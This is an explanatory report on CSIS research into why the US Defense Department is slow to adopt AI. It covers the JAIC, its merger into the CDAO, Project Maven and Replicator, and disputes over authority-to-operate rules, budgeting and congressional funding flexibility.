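# CSIS on the Pentagon's adoption of AI: the JAIC, the CDAO and Replicator

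## The Pentagon's first AI offices and the CSIS analysts who study them

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) is a nonprofit, bipartisan research organization in Washington that has worked on foreign policy and national security since 1962. Since 2022, its analysts have examined why the US Defense Department, also called the Department of War under a 2025 executive order, is slow to adopt artificial intelligence (AI). Much of the debate concerns two offices. The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) was the Pentagon's central AI office from 2018 to 2022, when the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) absorbed it. Pentagon leaders moved the CDAO down the hierarchy in 2025 and renamed it in 2026. The debate also covers Replicator, a 2023 initiative to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems.

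Former JAIC leaders wrote much of CSIS's work on the Pentagon's adoption of AI, and the official who created the CDAO had earlier been a CSIS executive.

### CSIS, its authors and its funders

Gregory C. Allen is the main author. He came to CSIS in April 2022 from the JAIC, where he had been director of strategy and policy. According to CSIS (2022), he had overseen the department's AI strategy. A year later CSIS opened what is now the Wadhwani AI Center, with Allen as founding director. Romesh Wadhwani, a software entrepreneur and CSIS trustee, funded it with $5 million (CSIS, 2023). Aalok Mehta, who had worked on AI policy at OpenAI and Google, became director in November 2025 (CSIS, 2025). On April 16, 2026, Allen, then a senior adviser to the center, announced on *The AI Policy Podcast* that he was leaving CSIS. He is now founder and chief executive of Decision Tree Research, which SEMICON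 Taiwan's conference biography, *Mr. Gregory Allen*, describes as an independent firm that studies the geopolitics of strategic technologies.

Allen's main paper on the subject is CSIS's *Six Questions* (2023), which sets out what the manager of a Pentagon AI program should be able to answer at the outset. He based it on a private roundtable and dozens of interviews with people in the Pentagon, allied governments and industry, many of whom spoke on condition of anonymity. Jack Shanahan, the retired Air Force general who was the JAIC's first director, commented on drafts. Shanahan and Nand Mulchandani, another former JAIC leader, had earlier written CSIS's *Software-Defined Warfare* (2022), which proposes redesigning the Pentagon around software.

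*Software-Defined Warfare* had no direct sponsor. *Six Questions* was sponsored by Applied Intuition, a Silicon Valley company that sells carmakers and the military software for building and testing autonomous vehicles. CSIS disclosed the support in the paper, in line with the policy stated in its *Financial Information*. Applied Intuition is also a general donor to CSIS. *Corporations*, CSIS's list of company gifts, lists its giving at $100,000 to $249,999 for fiscal year 2025, two years after Allen's paper. Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, RTX, General Dynamics and General Atomics each gave $250,000 or more that year. The Quincy Institute, a think tank that favors a more restrained US foreign policy, found that large Pentagon contractors gave CSIS $4.1 million between 2019 and 2023, the third-highest total among the 50 think tanks it tracked.

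Kathleen Hicks also links CSIS to the Pentagon's AI work. She was a senior vice president of CSIS and directed its International Security Program before serving as deputy secretary of defense, the department's second-ranking official, from 2021 to 2025. In that post she created the CDAO and launched Replicator. She and her former speechwriter have since told Replicator's story in *Move Fast and Scale* (Hicks and Sherman, 2026), which they call an insider account.

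These ties are valuable because people who have run a Pentagon program know which approvals delay it, and serving officials will tell them about contract and personnel troubles that seldom appear in public documents. But readers cannot check most of the interviews, and former JAIC officials have some reason to blame slow progress on the rules around their office rather than on their own choices there. The funder sells autonomy software, so it gains if the Pentagon buys such software faster, and the paper treats slow adoption as the problem to solve. Allen does warn against pursuing AI for its own sake. But he places testing whether a system performs as intended outside the paper's scope, and a vendor's interests in testing may well differ from a soldier's. The tie to Hicks looks less troubling, at least in this paper, since Allen wrote bluntly about the department while she was helping to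 run it.

### Who buys, who uses and who pays

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) puts the Defense Department at more than 2.8 million service members and civilians at over 4,800 sites. Several people there handle most equipment before anyone uses it in combat.

The military services (the Army, Navy, Air Force, Marine Corps and Space Force) organize and train forces and buy most of what those forces use. Eleven combatant commands direct the forces in operations. Seven cover regions, such as Indo-Pacific Command, which covers most of Asia and the Pacific, and four cover functions such as transport or cyber operations. The commands generally do not buy equipment at scale, but their needs are supposed to drive what the services buy. The secretary of defense is above both the services and the commands and has legal authority over the whole department. The secretary's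 office makes policy, plans and reviews budgets. The central AI offices belonged to this top layer, far from the units that would use their products and from the services, which held most of the money to pay for them.

Allen's CSIS paper illustrates the division with software for a surveillance drone. An Air Force program office in the United States develops the software on one network, and several combatant commands run it on their own networks. The commands discover the software's faults, but the program office has to fix them.

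Congress funds the Pentagon by category. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) on appropriations describes the yearly process. The president sends a budget request, subcommittees of the House and Senate appropriations committees hold hearings and draft bills, and both chambers must pass the same text. If they have not finished by October 1, when the fiscal year begins, Congress usually passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap that often holds spending at the previous year's rate.

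Those bills provide separate money for research, procurement, operations and construction, and it is generally illegal to spend one kind on another purpose. Pentagon staff call this the "color of money." In Allen's example, a laboratory with a large research budget cannot use it to construct a major new research building. That requires construction money, which comes from a bill that a different appropriations subcommittee drafts. Combatant commands mostly have no research money, so a command that wants new software usually has to persuade someone else to develop it.

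### Project Maven and the JAIC

The proposal for a central AI office came from the Defense Innovation Board, a panel from business, universities and nonprofits that advises Pentagon leaders. In October 2016 the board called for "a centralized, focused, well-resourced organization" for applied AI research, as the research institute GovAI recounts in *JAIC*, but the Pentagon began with something smaller.

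On April 26, 2017, Deputy Secretary of Defense Bob Work created the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, better known as Project Maven. His memo, the Defense Department's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), gave the team the narrow first task of automating part of the analysis of drone video in the campaign against the Islamic State. Drones and other sources had produced millions of hours of footage, more than analysts could keep up with. Maven's engineers were to build computer vision software to find and classify objects in the video and alert a human analyst. They started with 38 classes of objects, according to a Defense Department news article from that year.

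Work also directed the team to organize people to label data, then develop or buy algorithms, and find the computing power to run them. In 90-day sprints, the team would fit the results into programs of record, which are acquisition programs that already have their own approved line in the defense budget. The under secretary of defense for intelligence oversaw the team, and Jack Shanahan, then a serving lieutenant general, ran it in its first year. He hoped Maven would reach beyond drone video, and said it was meant to be the "spark that kindles the flame front of artificial intelligence" across the department.

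On June 27, 2018, fourteen months after Work's memo, Deputy Secretary Patrick Shanahan directed the Pentagon's chief information officer, who is in charge of the department's networks and cybersecurity, to set up the central office, the JAIC. Shanahan had succeeded Work and is no relation to the general. "Speed and security are of the essence," he wrote, as quoted in Military Times' *DoD stands up its artificial intelligence hub* (2018), and he told every office to give reasonable support. That August, Congress passed a defense authorization act whose section 238 called for a joint effort to move AI into operational use, which gave the JAIC a legal basis.

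Dana Deasy, the chief information officer, explained the JAIC's purpose to a House subcommittee that December. In *Department of Defense's Artificial Intelligence Structure, Investments, and Applications*, Deasy (2018) said that research agencies such as DARPA would keep working on the next generation of AI, while the JAIC would get existing technology into use. For problems that cut across the services, the JAIC would lead "national mission initiatives" with staff on loan from around the department. For a problem that belonged to one service or command, that organization would run the project and the JAIC would help with tools, cloud computing and advice.

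One of the early national projects dealt with maintenance. It began with H-60 helicopters because there was enough data to train algorithms and the Pentagon could measure the return. Another project aimed to shorten searches after hurricanes and wildfires, using tools from Maven. A third focused on detecting intruders in military networks, and the JAIC also planned to absorb Maven's drone video work. Deasy wanted each project to produce shared data and reusable software so that the next team would not have to start from nothing.

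The JAIC had little authority over AI projects elsewhere in the Pentagon. It would coordinate all those above $15 million, a threshold that the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) gives as an annual figure. Deasy said this meant getting the services to use common tools, manage data well and test rigorously, but not controlling how they ran their projects or the money for them. Deasy, who had managed a technology budget of more than $9 billion at JPMorgan Chase, told Congress that the JAIC would take a larger role in the services' AI programs "over time, when properly resourced."

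In the defense authorization act for 2021, Congress amended section 238 so that the JAIC reported to the deputy secretary instead of the chief information officer. In August 2021, the Pentagon's acquisition chief gave the center authority to make its own purchases. Neither change gave it any authority over the services' budgets.

### The merger into the CDAO

By 2021 the JAIC was one of four digital organizations around the secretary's office. The Defense Digital Service was a team of technologists who solved urgent software and security problems and reported directly to the secretary. The chief data officer managed data policy and by law reported to the chief information officer. The comptroller, the Pentagon's budget chief, oversaw Advana, a platform that combines the department's financial, logistics and other business data for analysis.

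On December 8, 2021, Hicks ordered the creation of a chief digital and AI officer who would report directly to her. In her memo, she named the JAIC, the Defense Digital Service and the chief data officer. On February 1, 2022, she added Advana in the memo that put the new office into initial operation, the Defense Department's *Initial Operating Capability of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2022).

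Hicks's stated reason was that the department had made progress with data and AI, but "stronger alignment and synchronization are needed." A senior official gave reporters a fuller explanation on condition of anonymity, according to Federal News Network. The official said the Pentagon had set up its digital offices so that each worked "as if the others don't exist," which kept anyone from combining their efforts or seeing where they overlapped or left gaps. This somewhat overstated the separation. By the CDAO's own account, the JAIC and the chief data officer had jointly started a program in 2021 to bring AI and data tools to the combatant commands, and the Defense Digital Service had given the other data teams technical advice.

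The same official also argued that the chief information officer's office should concentrate on cybersecurity and infrastructure, and that data and AI were "a wholly separate function" that private companies had already moved elsewhere. John Sherman, then the chief information officer, told reporters that the merger would give the department "end-to-end" cohesion, from data collection to advanced analytics, according to The Watch's *U.S. Defense Department moves closer to digital cohesion*.

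Outside analysts found this persuasive. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), another think tank, published the fullest case for the merger, *Why DoD's New Approach to Data and Artificial Intelligence Should Enhance National Defense*. The article argues that algorithms need data, and that the Pentagon's data was scattered among offices that did not share it. It cites a count by the company Govini of fifteen departments and organizations that worked on AI and related technologies in fiscal year 2021, often without formal coordination. According to the article, the JAIC had tried to advise on policy, fund research and build tools all at once, but it had too little policy weight to advise well, too little engineering strength to build tools well, and no way to make the services adopt anything. The article's one serious concern about the merger was that later leaders might care less about AI,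 and that the subject could fade without an office devoted to it alone.

The merger dealt more with the offices around the secretary than with the services. The CDAO inherited the JAIC's acquisition and hiring powers and a legal right of access to all Pentagon data, and it could ask for waivers from department rules. But in the Defense Department's *Role Clarity for the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2022), issued the same day, Hicks left networks and cloud computing with the chief information officer, early research with the under secretary for research and engineering, and budgeting with the comptroller. The CDAO would lead the adoption of AI from operational prototypes onward, but it still needed the services to pay for what came after the prototype.

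The separation from the chief information officer was also incomplete. A 2019 law required the chief data officer to report through that office, so Hicks moved the data staff to the CDAO, left the chief data officer's formal reporting line unchanged, and asked for draft legislation to change it. Sherman, the CDAO's first acting head, remained chief information officer while he led it.

In late April 2022 Hicks named a permanent chief, Craig Martell, who had led machine learning at the ride-share company Lyft and had never worked in the Pentagon. The CDAO became fully operational on June 1, the date Hicks had set in December, as Colin Demarest reported for the trade outlet C4ISRNET. The Pentagon did not expect to finish moving the staff and money until October.

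## Why CSIS says military AI projects stall

In *Six Questions*, which CSIS published in May 2023, Gregory Allen blames the slow adoption of AI mainly on how the Pentagon works and much less on the state of the technology. He bases this on a roundtable, mostly anonymous interviews and his own three years in the department.

Allen opens with a July 2022 news article about a Ukrainian army unit that was using computer vision to find camouflaged enemy targets. Two volunteer software engineers had built the program in weeks, working directly with the soldiers and revising it based on their feedback. He contrasts this with Pentagon software projects, which routinely take years even when they involve no AI. In an interview for DefenseScoop's *‘It’s about the DOD’*, he said that if Ukrainians can move so fast, much of what makes it hard for the Pentagon "is not about AI."

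Allen holds that an AI program needs a suitable mission, data, access to networks, skilled staff, feedback from users, and money in the budget of every organization involved. He writes that trouble with any one of these is enough to make a program fail.

### Mission and data

To explain what makes a mission suitable, Allen describes a car factory that produces 10 engines and 100 wheels a month. Each car needs one engine and four wheels, so the factory has enough wheels for 25 cars but can make only 10. If a new AI system triples wheel production to 300, enough for 75 cars, the factory still makes only 10 because it has no more engines.

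Allen applies this to air war. In recent war games that the research institute RAND ran for the Air Force, a common worry was that long-range missiles would destroy runways and fuel tanks. If those strikes decide the battle, stealthier fighters may do little to change the result. A program manager should therefore find the bottleneck before asking whether AI can relieve it.

Allen's example of a good fit is the satellite company Maxar, which estimates that human analysts would need 85 years to identify every object in one day of its imagery. Its software first picks out images that seem to show recent changes, and the analysts start with those. They double-check the software's work where errors would matter. Allen's example of a bad fit is the "AI commander" that some American and Chinese military circles hoped for after the program AlphaGo beat the world champion at Go in 2016. A computer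 can simulate Go exactly, so AlphaGo could generate almost unlimited accurate practice games. But a system that practiced on a simulated war might only learn to exploit the simulation's mistakes.

Training data is hard to get, even though the Pentagon has huge archives. Allen expected most military AI to use supervised learning, in which people label examples and the software learns to reproduce the labels. A satellite image classifier needs tens of thousands of labeled images for each kind of object, and the labelers have to be consistent. Colin Carroll, a former official who worked on Project Maven from the beginning, said in 2022 that it had a research budget of $257 million a year and 400 people labeling images in eight-hour shifts. He knew of nothing close to this elsewhere in the department.

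Even this did not prepare Maven for every region. Its labeled images came largely from operations in Africa and the Middle East. A former official told Allen that a model trained on desert scenes under a clear sky and high sun performs worse in a snowy landscape. Such models learn whatever patterns separate the labels, including irrelevant ones. Researchers at the University of Washington trained a classifier on photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier then mistook huskies on snow for wolves. Testing it on photographs with the same pattern would not have revealed the fault. This is a serious problem for a military that may have to fight where it has collected little data.

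Much of the data that does exist belongs to another office or to a contractor. One senior executive told Allen that negotiating data rights and sharing agreements took more of their time than anything else. Some maintenance teams still kept records with pen and paper.

### Permission to run on Pentagon networks

The Pentagon's information network consists of about 15,000 separate environments across 46 organizations. Software needs an authority to operate (ATO) before it can run on any of them. The office that wants to use the software writes extensive documentation to show that the software meets the security rules for that network's classification level, plus any rules the host organization has added. An authorizing official weighs the benefits and risks and approves or refuses the request. Most organizations have only one such official for all their systems.

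Experts at the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for much of the federal government, estimate that getting an ATO routinely takes 6 to 18 months across the government. Some people argue that it usually takes longer for AI software at the Pentagon. Finished software has to wait too, even if another part of the Pentagon has already approved it.

AI developers face delays before they have built anything. Many kinds of military data are not allowed to leave government networks, so developers have to bring their tools to the data, and those tools need approval. Outside the government, a developer can just download TensorFlow, a free toolkit for building AI models. Getting permission to install it on a Pentagon network may take specialists months, and the permission would probably not cover later versions.

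One interviewee told Allen that authorizing officials can damage their careers much more easily by wrongly approving software than by wrongly refusing it. When a refusal leaves a unit without a useful tool, the unit bears the consequences. An unplanned change to the software can also send a program office back to the start of the authorization process, so many offices avoid major changes, including ones that users would welcome. Aaron Weis, then the Navy's chief information officer, thought this harmed security, because software can go three years without an update and become unsafe.

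With a continuous ATO, the official approves the way a team develops, tests and reviews its software, and the team can then release new versions without applying again. The first approval still takes just as long. Under the Pentagon's February 2022 guidance, a continuous ATO does not expire as long as the team keeps risk at the required level. Teams that use Platform One, an Air Force software service with this kind of approval, reported releasing updates more than ten times a day. But the approval has to cover the users' networks as well as the developers' own.

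Some programs avoid needing an authority to operate (ATO) by having a contractor own the equipment and sell the military only the data, as companies did for the Navy's Task Force 59. These systems are hard to connect to classified networks. Allen told DefenseScoop that ATO rules exist for a good reason, but that Ukraine's lack of them helps explain its speed.

### Experts and users

When Allen wrote, new computer science PhDs with AI skills could reportedly earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year in industry, often more than twice a four-star general's pay. By his figures, the United States produced fewer than 2,000 computer science PhDs in 2021, and fewer than 0.7 percent of them, or fewer than 14 people, went into government.

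Allen gives more attention to what happens to the experts who do join. One organization made a PhD in AI the direct supervisor of more than 40 people, which meant writing more than 80 performance reviews a year, two for each person. Another hired a developer to build AI, then assigned the developer to oversee contractors on the grounds that "the government doesn't write code." The Army often put its operations research analysts, the soldiers with the most relevant training, into budgeting jobs. New employees could wait more than a year for the security clearance they needed to start their real work. These examples are persuasive because they are specific, but Allen does not estimate how many experts had similar experiences.

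Allen's argument about users concerns how the Pentagon wrote requirements. At the time, a combatant command's needs went through the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS), the Joint Staff's process for setting out what a new system had to do. Allen credits it with preventing duplication and helping equipment work together. But it was based on the assumption that officials could describe a system correctly and then leave the description unchanged through several years of development.

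AI development is usually iterative. A team builds a rough version, users try it, and their complaints and data shape the next one. Users often cannot tell what they need until they have seen what the software gets wrong. Several experienced program managers told Allen that critical requirements often emerged long after the contract was signed. Contractors would talk briefly with users, leave, and return months or years later with a tool that did not meet their needs. The users were partly responsible, since many were busy and regarded helping developers as extra work.

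Allen left his recommendations for a second paper, which he was preparing in May 2023. CSIS appears never to have published it. The nearest substitute is *Written Statement of Gregory C. Allen*, a three-page text he wrote late that year for a Senate forum on national security. In it, he asked Congress to fund shared computing infrastructure on the model of Platform One, create programs of record for a few important uses of AI, make it easier for combatant commands to help developers, and improve careers for technical staff. He did not mention ATOs, although they had taken up much of his first paper.

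### Mulchandani and Shanahan's software-first plan

CSIS published *Software-Defined Warfare*, by Nand Mulchandani and Jack Shanahan, in September 2022, eight months before Allen's paper. It traces many of the Pentagon's failures to its monopoly on fighting the nation's wars. No competitor can put the Pentagon out of business for using old technology, so it can keep using it until a foreign military forces it to change. Mulchandani and Shanahan propose a different remedy from Allen's, which is to build the Pentagon's forces the way technology companies build data centers.

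In a modern data center, central software divides the work among many cheap, interchangeable machines. If one fails, another takes over. Mulchandani and Shanahan contrast this with an aircraft carrier, which costs more than $10 billion and leaves its strike group nearly useless if it sinks. They favor large numbers of cheap, disposable systems that common software can coordinate.

To connect the equipment, each weapon or sensor would have an application programming interface, a standard set of commands that other software can use to direct it or check its status. Engineers could also add these interfaces to old equipment, replacing some of the telephone calls and manual steps that commanders rely on. Equipment would report its condition automatically, whereas in 2022 getting that data often meant pulling a hard drive out of an aircraft and shipping it across the country. Developers would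 also retrain AI models for each region and send the updates directly to equipment in the field.

Both papers say that AI software is never finished and that developers need a close connection to where it is used. But Allen starts with a program manager who needs permission, data and staff, while Mulchandani and Shanahan start with the design of the systems and say little about approvals or hiring. Faster approvals alone could leave the Pentagon with more programs that cannot exchange data. But a common architecture would need the consent of the same services and authorizing officials who now delay individual programs. Mulchandani and Shanahan concede that "implementation is now the hard part."

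The data center comparison also has limits. A technology company owns its machines and can usually count on the connections between them, while the Pentagon has thousands of systems from hundreds of vendors, and an enemy will try to jam their signals. To address this, Mulchandani and Shanahan propose letting each drone fly and track targets by itself. That would also save labor, since a single Predator or Reaper system can require about 100 people. But small drones still mostly lack the autonomy to do this.

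War on the Rocks, an online defense magazine, later described the software-first view as fully embedded in current Pentagon programs. Its examples, a strategy for connecting sensors with commanders and the goals of Replicator, are better evidence of officials' aims than of the capabilities units have. Shanahan gave organizational change more weight in a later paper for SCSP (2025), a think tank that studies technology and national security. He wrote that AI-enabled autonomy would require continuous experimentation and reform as well as new technology.

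### How well the diagnosis holds up

Allen's interviews show that the barriers are real, but they cannot show how common each one is or which does the most damage. He calls the Pentagon's own barriers the most significant "by far" without counting delayed programs or comparing causes. His account of data also weakens that claim, because a vision model that fails in snow has a technical fault, and carmakers face the same kind of problem. Tesla's head of AI said in 2021 that teaching a car to recognize fire hydrants could take 10,000 to 50,000 examples.

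The comparison with Ukraine is weaker than it looks, since Ukraine was fighting for survival. Steckler (2026) reports in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* that Ukraine took one to two years on average to test and approve an unmanned system before 2022, and has since cut that to as little as two weeks. Ukraine's peacetime bureaucracy was also slow, so the war probably explains much of the gap that Allen attributes to the Pentagon. A Ukrainian soldier told Steckler that if a cheap system fails, "we simply stop using it," which the Pentagon could not do with a fighter jet.

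Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, wrote the study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, another Washington think tank. He groups the barriers under eight headings: technical problems, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industry, testing, integration into units, and human oversight. He puts technical problems first, arguing that the other barriers do not matter until a system works. The best object detection models that fit on small devices perform about 30 percent worse than their laboratory versions. More capable models, which can reason about a scene, run too slowly on such hardware for use in combat.

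Steckler and Allen disagree partly because they wrote about different technologies. Allen wrote mostly about software, while Steckler's case study is autonomous drones, which have to carry their own computers and batteries. Steckler says software-only AI tools are easier to build and spread. He also relies on interviews and personal experience, so his study cannot measure the relative size of the barriers either.

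Steckler adds causes that Allen mostly passes over. Starting in 2014, the Army paired Apache helicopters with Shadow drones that took too long to launch and could not fly in winds the Apaches could handle. Some units left the drones behind when they deployed. The Army still kept the program until 2025. Steckler argues that this was partly because the Army promoted officers who reported success and gave junior leaders few ways to object. Better feedback would have helped, as Allen would expect, but only if commanders had been willing to hear it.

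Testing can also delay a system after a fast start. The Navy awarded a contract for the MQ-8C Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, in 2012 and flew it the next year, but did not clear it for operations until 2019. Steckler nonetheless criticizes the Pentagon's 2025 decision to cut its testing office's staff by nearly 74 percent, because he thinks soldiers will use AI only if they trust it. In 2024, a warship captain facing Houthi attacks put off installing an AI software update because he was unsure about using it in combat. Steckler's argument is an important correction to Allen's paper, which leaves out testing and so gives little help in telling needless delays from useful ones.

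Some American units have overcome the barriers without a war for national survival. *Building the Tech Coalition*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, examines how an Army corps came to use the Maven Smart System, the software that grew out of Project Maven. It finds the same conditions as in earlier successes: senior leaders who championed the program, flexible contracts and funding, capable leaders at the front, direct access to operations, and mature technology. Most of these support Allen's emphasis on organization, though the need for mature technology supports Steckler's view.

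### What has changed since 2023

General-purpose models have reduced the need for some of the labeling that Allen described. Large language models learn mostly from unlabeled text, and one model can summarize reports or write code without a new labeled dataset for each task. The Pentagon has added such models to Maven. Steckler cites an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency who said that computer vision had raised the number of targets the military could process each day from fewer than 100 to 1,000, and that Anthropic's model Claude then raised it to 5,000.

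These figures show that the Pentagon can use AI on a large scale, but it is less clear whether it chose the right bottleneck to address. US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war with Iran, yet Steckler finds that they struggled to achieve favorable strategic results through bombing. Target processing, like the wheels in Allen's factory, may not have been the bottleneck.

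General-purpose models are less useful for specialized sensors, and they cannot use records that another office will not share. In 2024, the manager of an Army AI project said the service's data was in "pretty tough shape," scattered and unlabeled. A Navy technology officer said the fleet was capturing only a tiny percentage of the data its warships produce.

The rules have changed more. The Pentagon has abolished JCIDS, although Steckler warns that companies may now be less sure what to build. The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), a departmentwide software instruction, took effect on September 8, 2026. Under it, organizations are to plan for continuous authorization, involve users regularly and keep requirements flexible. Software teams are to produce standard, machine-readable security evidence, and authorizing officials "will accept this standard evidence" instead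 of repeating another office's assessment. This addresses Allen's complaint that software approved in one part of the Pentagon has to go through approval again in the next.

The instruction also covers code written by AI. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that developers remain accountable for such code and that a person has to approve any AI-generated change that affects security or safety.

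Three months is too short to judge the results. The 2022 guidance had already encouraged continuous ATOs, but it did not solve the problem. The evidence that officials must accept will list remaining risks, so an official who fears blame can still find a reason to refuse. The instruction also exempts software funded with early research and prototype money until it moves into acquisition or use. Many AI projects begin with that funding, and their developers may still wait for permission to install basic tools.

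Another gap is specific to AI. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) took an imaginary AI program and an ordinary software program through the planning steps of the Software Acquisition Pathway, which the Pentagon introduced in 2020 and the new instruction prefers for all software purchases. The guidance worked well for cybersecurity and for delivering software in small pieces, but it gave weak or no direction on managing training data, tracing how a model was built, or deciding when to retrain it. Lugo and Davis reviewed policy documents from before the new instruction and did not follow any real programs. Still, they point to a problem that faster approvals cannot solve. The new instruction requires organizations to set performance benchmarks for AI and monitor them during use, but each office still has to decide for itself how much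 failure to accept if, for example, its model starts to fail in snow.

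## Who should control the Pentagon's AI offices and AI money

Faster approvals do little to help an AI project if no organization has budgeted to buy the result. Congress sets detailed limits on Pentagon spending, the military services hold most of the money, and no central AI office has ever controlled the services' budgets. People who want faster adoption disagree about how much financial freedom Congress should allow the Pentagon and how much power the AI office needs.

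### Task Force 59 and the missing buyer

The Pentagon allocates money through Planning, Programming, Budgeting and Execution (PPBE). Officials set priorities, fit programs into a five-year spending plan, turn the plan's first year into a request to Congress, and spend what Congress appropriates. In *Six Questions*, Allen credits this process with keeping defense spending under the control of elected leaders and protecting long projects, such as nuclear submarines, from gaps in funding. But he objects that it divides research, procurement and operations among different organizations. The division suits hardware, which goes from a laboratory to a factory to a unit, but not software, which teams keep developing while people use it. Officials who tried to combine development and operations told Allen that colleagues saw this as intruding on other offices' responsibilities.

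His main example is Task Force 59, a unit of the Navy's command in the Middle East that tested commercial unmanned systems and AI in exercises every 90 days. Nearly all its money was for operations and maintenance. Under the "color of money" rules, the task force could buy services with those funds but generally could not pay for research. The companies therefore kept the equipment and sold the Navy "data as a service."

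In practice, the companies did research the whole time. An official told Allen that between exercises the companies changed their hardware every month and their software every week. During exercises, when they could watch sailors use the systems, they changed hardware within a week and software within a day, sometimes updating the software several times a day. An executive at one company said no Pentagon research program had ever pushed the company as hard.

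But this speed did not lead to large orders. When Allen wrote in 2023, the Navy had no program office to buy the results at scale. To create one, or to change an existing office's plans, officials would have had to go through the requirements and PPBE processes, which Allen thought would probably take years. Companies had to decide whether to keep investing without knowing if orders would come. The chief executive of a large AI company told Allen he had ordered his staff not to pursue Pentagon work, because "you never make any money" even after delivering exactly what the Pentagon wants.

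### Allen's case for more flexible funding

In 2020 the Pentagon created a budget category for software, meant to loosen these divisions. Allen writes that Congress approved 16 programs for the first pilot, then rejected all the additional ones the Pentagon proposed for fiscal years 2022 and 2023. He reports that the Senate's defense appropriations subcommittee first wanted better data on how the programs were using the money and whether the flexibility had improved their management.

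Allen called this caution "penny-wise and pound-foolish," arguing that the existing system wastes far more than weaker oversight of the pilots would. Task Force 59 makes the claim plausible, but he did not estimate the waste in either case, and the appropriators had said they lacked data from the pilots.

In his statement to the Senate AI forum later that year, Allen said he wanted Congress to fund computing infrastructure that the whole department, or at least a whole service, could share. Each program of record, he said, usually buys and maintains its own computers. This makes the spending easy for appropriators to track, but it fills command centers with one-of-a-kind machines that can't easily share data, and each new program has to start almost from scratch. He also said that rules on staffing and on what each type of appropriation can pay for made it much too hard for combatant commands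 to give developers time and feedback, and discouraged the commands from sharing operational data.

Allen's request for new programs of record fits awkwardly with his criticism of PPBE, the process that produces them. He acknowledged that the programs needed improvement, but he had seen AI projects outside them struggle to find an organization to maintain their software after development. He thought the cheap autonomous systems the Pentagon wanted for Replicator would suit a new program.

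### The Senate appropriators' reply

The Senate Appropriations Committee made the opposing case in *Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2024* (July 2023). It wrote that many of the controls reformers wanted to relax were responses to earlier financial mismanagement, cost growth and unrealistic schedules. Auditors still could not give an opinion on the Pentagon's financial statements, so the committee urged caution. It also argued that a blanket power to start programs outside the yearly budget would undermine Congress's constitutional authority over spending.

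The committee also said the Pentagon was not fully using the budget flexibility it already had. Congress lets the department transfer some money during the year to unforeseen needs of higher priority. By May 2023, the department had used 34 percent of its $6 billion in general transfer authority for fiscal year 2022. Another authority let it spend up to $650 million a year on urgent operational needs without asking Congress to move the money. Over three years, it had used about $84 million of the $1.95 billion available.

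Congress had not usually refused new programs either. From fiscal year 2020 through 2022, the Pentagon asked to start 39 programs in the middle of the year. All four defense committees approved 25 in full, and the House or Senate appropriators did not approve seven. The committee also described what could go wrong when the Pentagon moved fast. The Navy had used a rapid program to buy five very large unmanned submarines by January 2023. The project was at least $242 million over its original estimate and more than three years late, and the Navy had not received any of the submarines.

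These figures make it hard to blame Congress for every delay, but they only partly address the problem of Task Force 59. Money the Pentagon moves within one year may start a program, but a supplier deciding whether to expand needs some assurance of orders in later years. The figures also do not explain why officials left so much authority unused. The committee wrote that slow processing inside the Pentagon and the White House budget office could delay transfer requests, which is close to Allen's diagnosis.

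The committee partly agreed with him about the gap after development, but blamed the Pentagon's planning. It withheld support from the Rapid Defense Experimentation Reserve, a Pentagon fund for joint experiments, because the department had not fully budgeted to produce, field and maintain the successful projects. Instead, it paid for similar work through the services' own funds.

Appropriators have been willing to loosen rules for a specific problem. When one-year funding did not fit changing ship repair schedules, they moved more than $1 billion a year of that work to money the Navy could spend over three years. They also recommended letting the Pentagon move larger sums without prior approval. In March 2024, a commission that Congress had created to study PPBE issued 28 recommendations, but that August Senate appropriators declined to support its broad redesign, as Bertuca reported in *Senate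 appropriators withhold support from budget reform commission's key recommendations* (2024). It is unclear whether Congress has expanded the software pilot since then.

### Maven gets its own budget line

Project Maven shows how long a successful AI project can wait for a permanent place in the budget. In 2022, Pentagon leaders began dividing it between the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which took over its computer vision work, and the CDAO, which paid for the Maven Smart System, a platform built by the data company Palantir that commanders use to view intelligence and choose targets. That October, an official blamed Congress for delaying the change, as Demarest reported in *Pentagon's Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says* (2022). The NGA's part became a program of record in 2023, according to a Palantir press release that DefenseScoop (2026) quoted.

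Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg ordered the Smart System to become a program of record too, but not until March 9, 2026. He wrote that this would provide "the stable funding and resourcing necessary" to develop it and spread its use, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). DefenseScoop reported that his memo gave officials almost two dozen directions to complete by the end of September. For fiscal year 2027, the Pentagon requested $2.3 billion for the Smart System and a related battle management platform, the Joint Fires Network.

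By then every combatant command was using the system. It reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, by Allen and research assistant Matt Mande. By September 2026, it had more than 100,000, Harper reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026). The Pentagon's AI chief said it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, according to Croxton's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026).

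A project can therefore spread widely before it becomes a program of record. But Maven had senior sponsors from the start and an unusually large research budget, so it is weak evidence of how a smaller project would fare. Feinberg's reason for the change supports Allen's view that successful AI projects need a stable place in the budget.

A permanent program can also make the Pentagon more dependent on its supplier. The Business Standard's *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system* says the change locks in long-term use of Palantir's technology. The Pentagon had already learned the risks of relying on one company. Anthropic supplied all the language models inside Maven until a contract dispute in 2026, when the Pentagon ordered its vendors to remove Anthropic's models from their military work. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said the department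 would never again depend on a single model. Palantir says its platform can run models from many companies, but the Pentagon would still depend on the platform.

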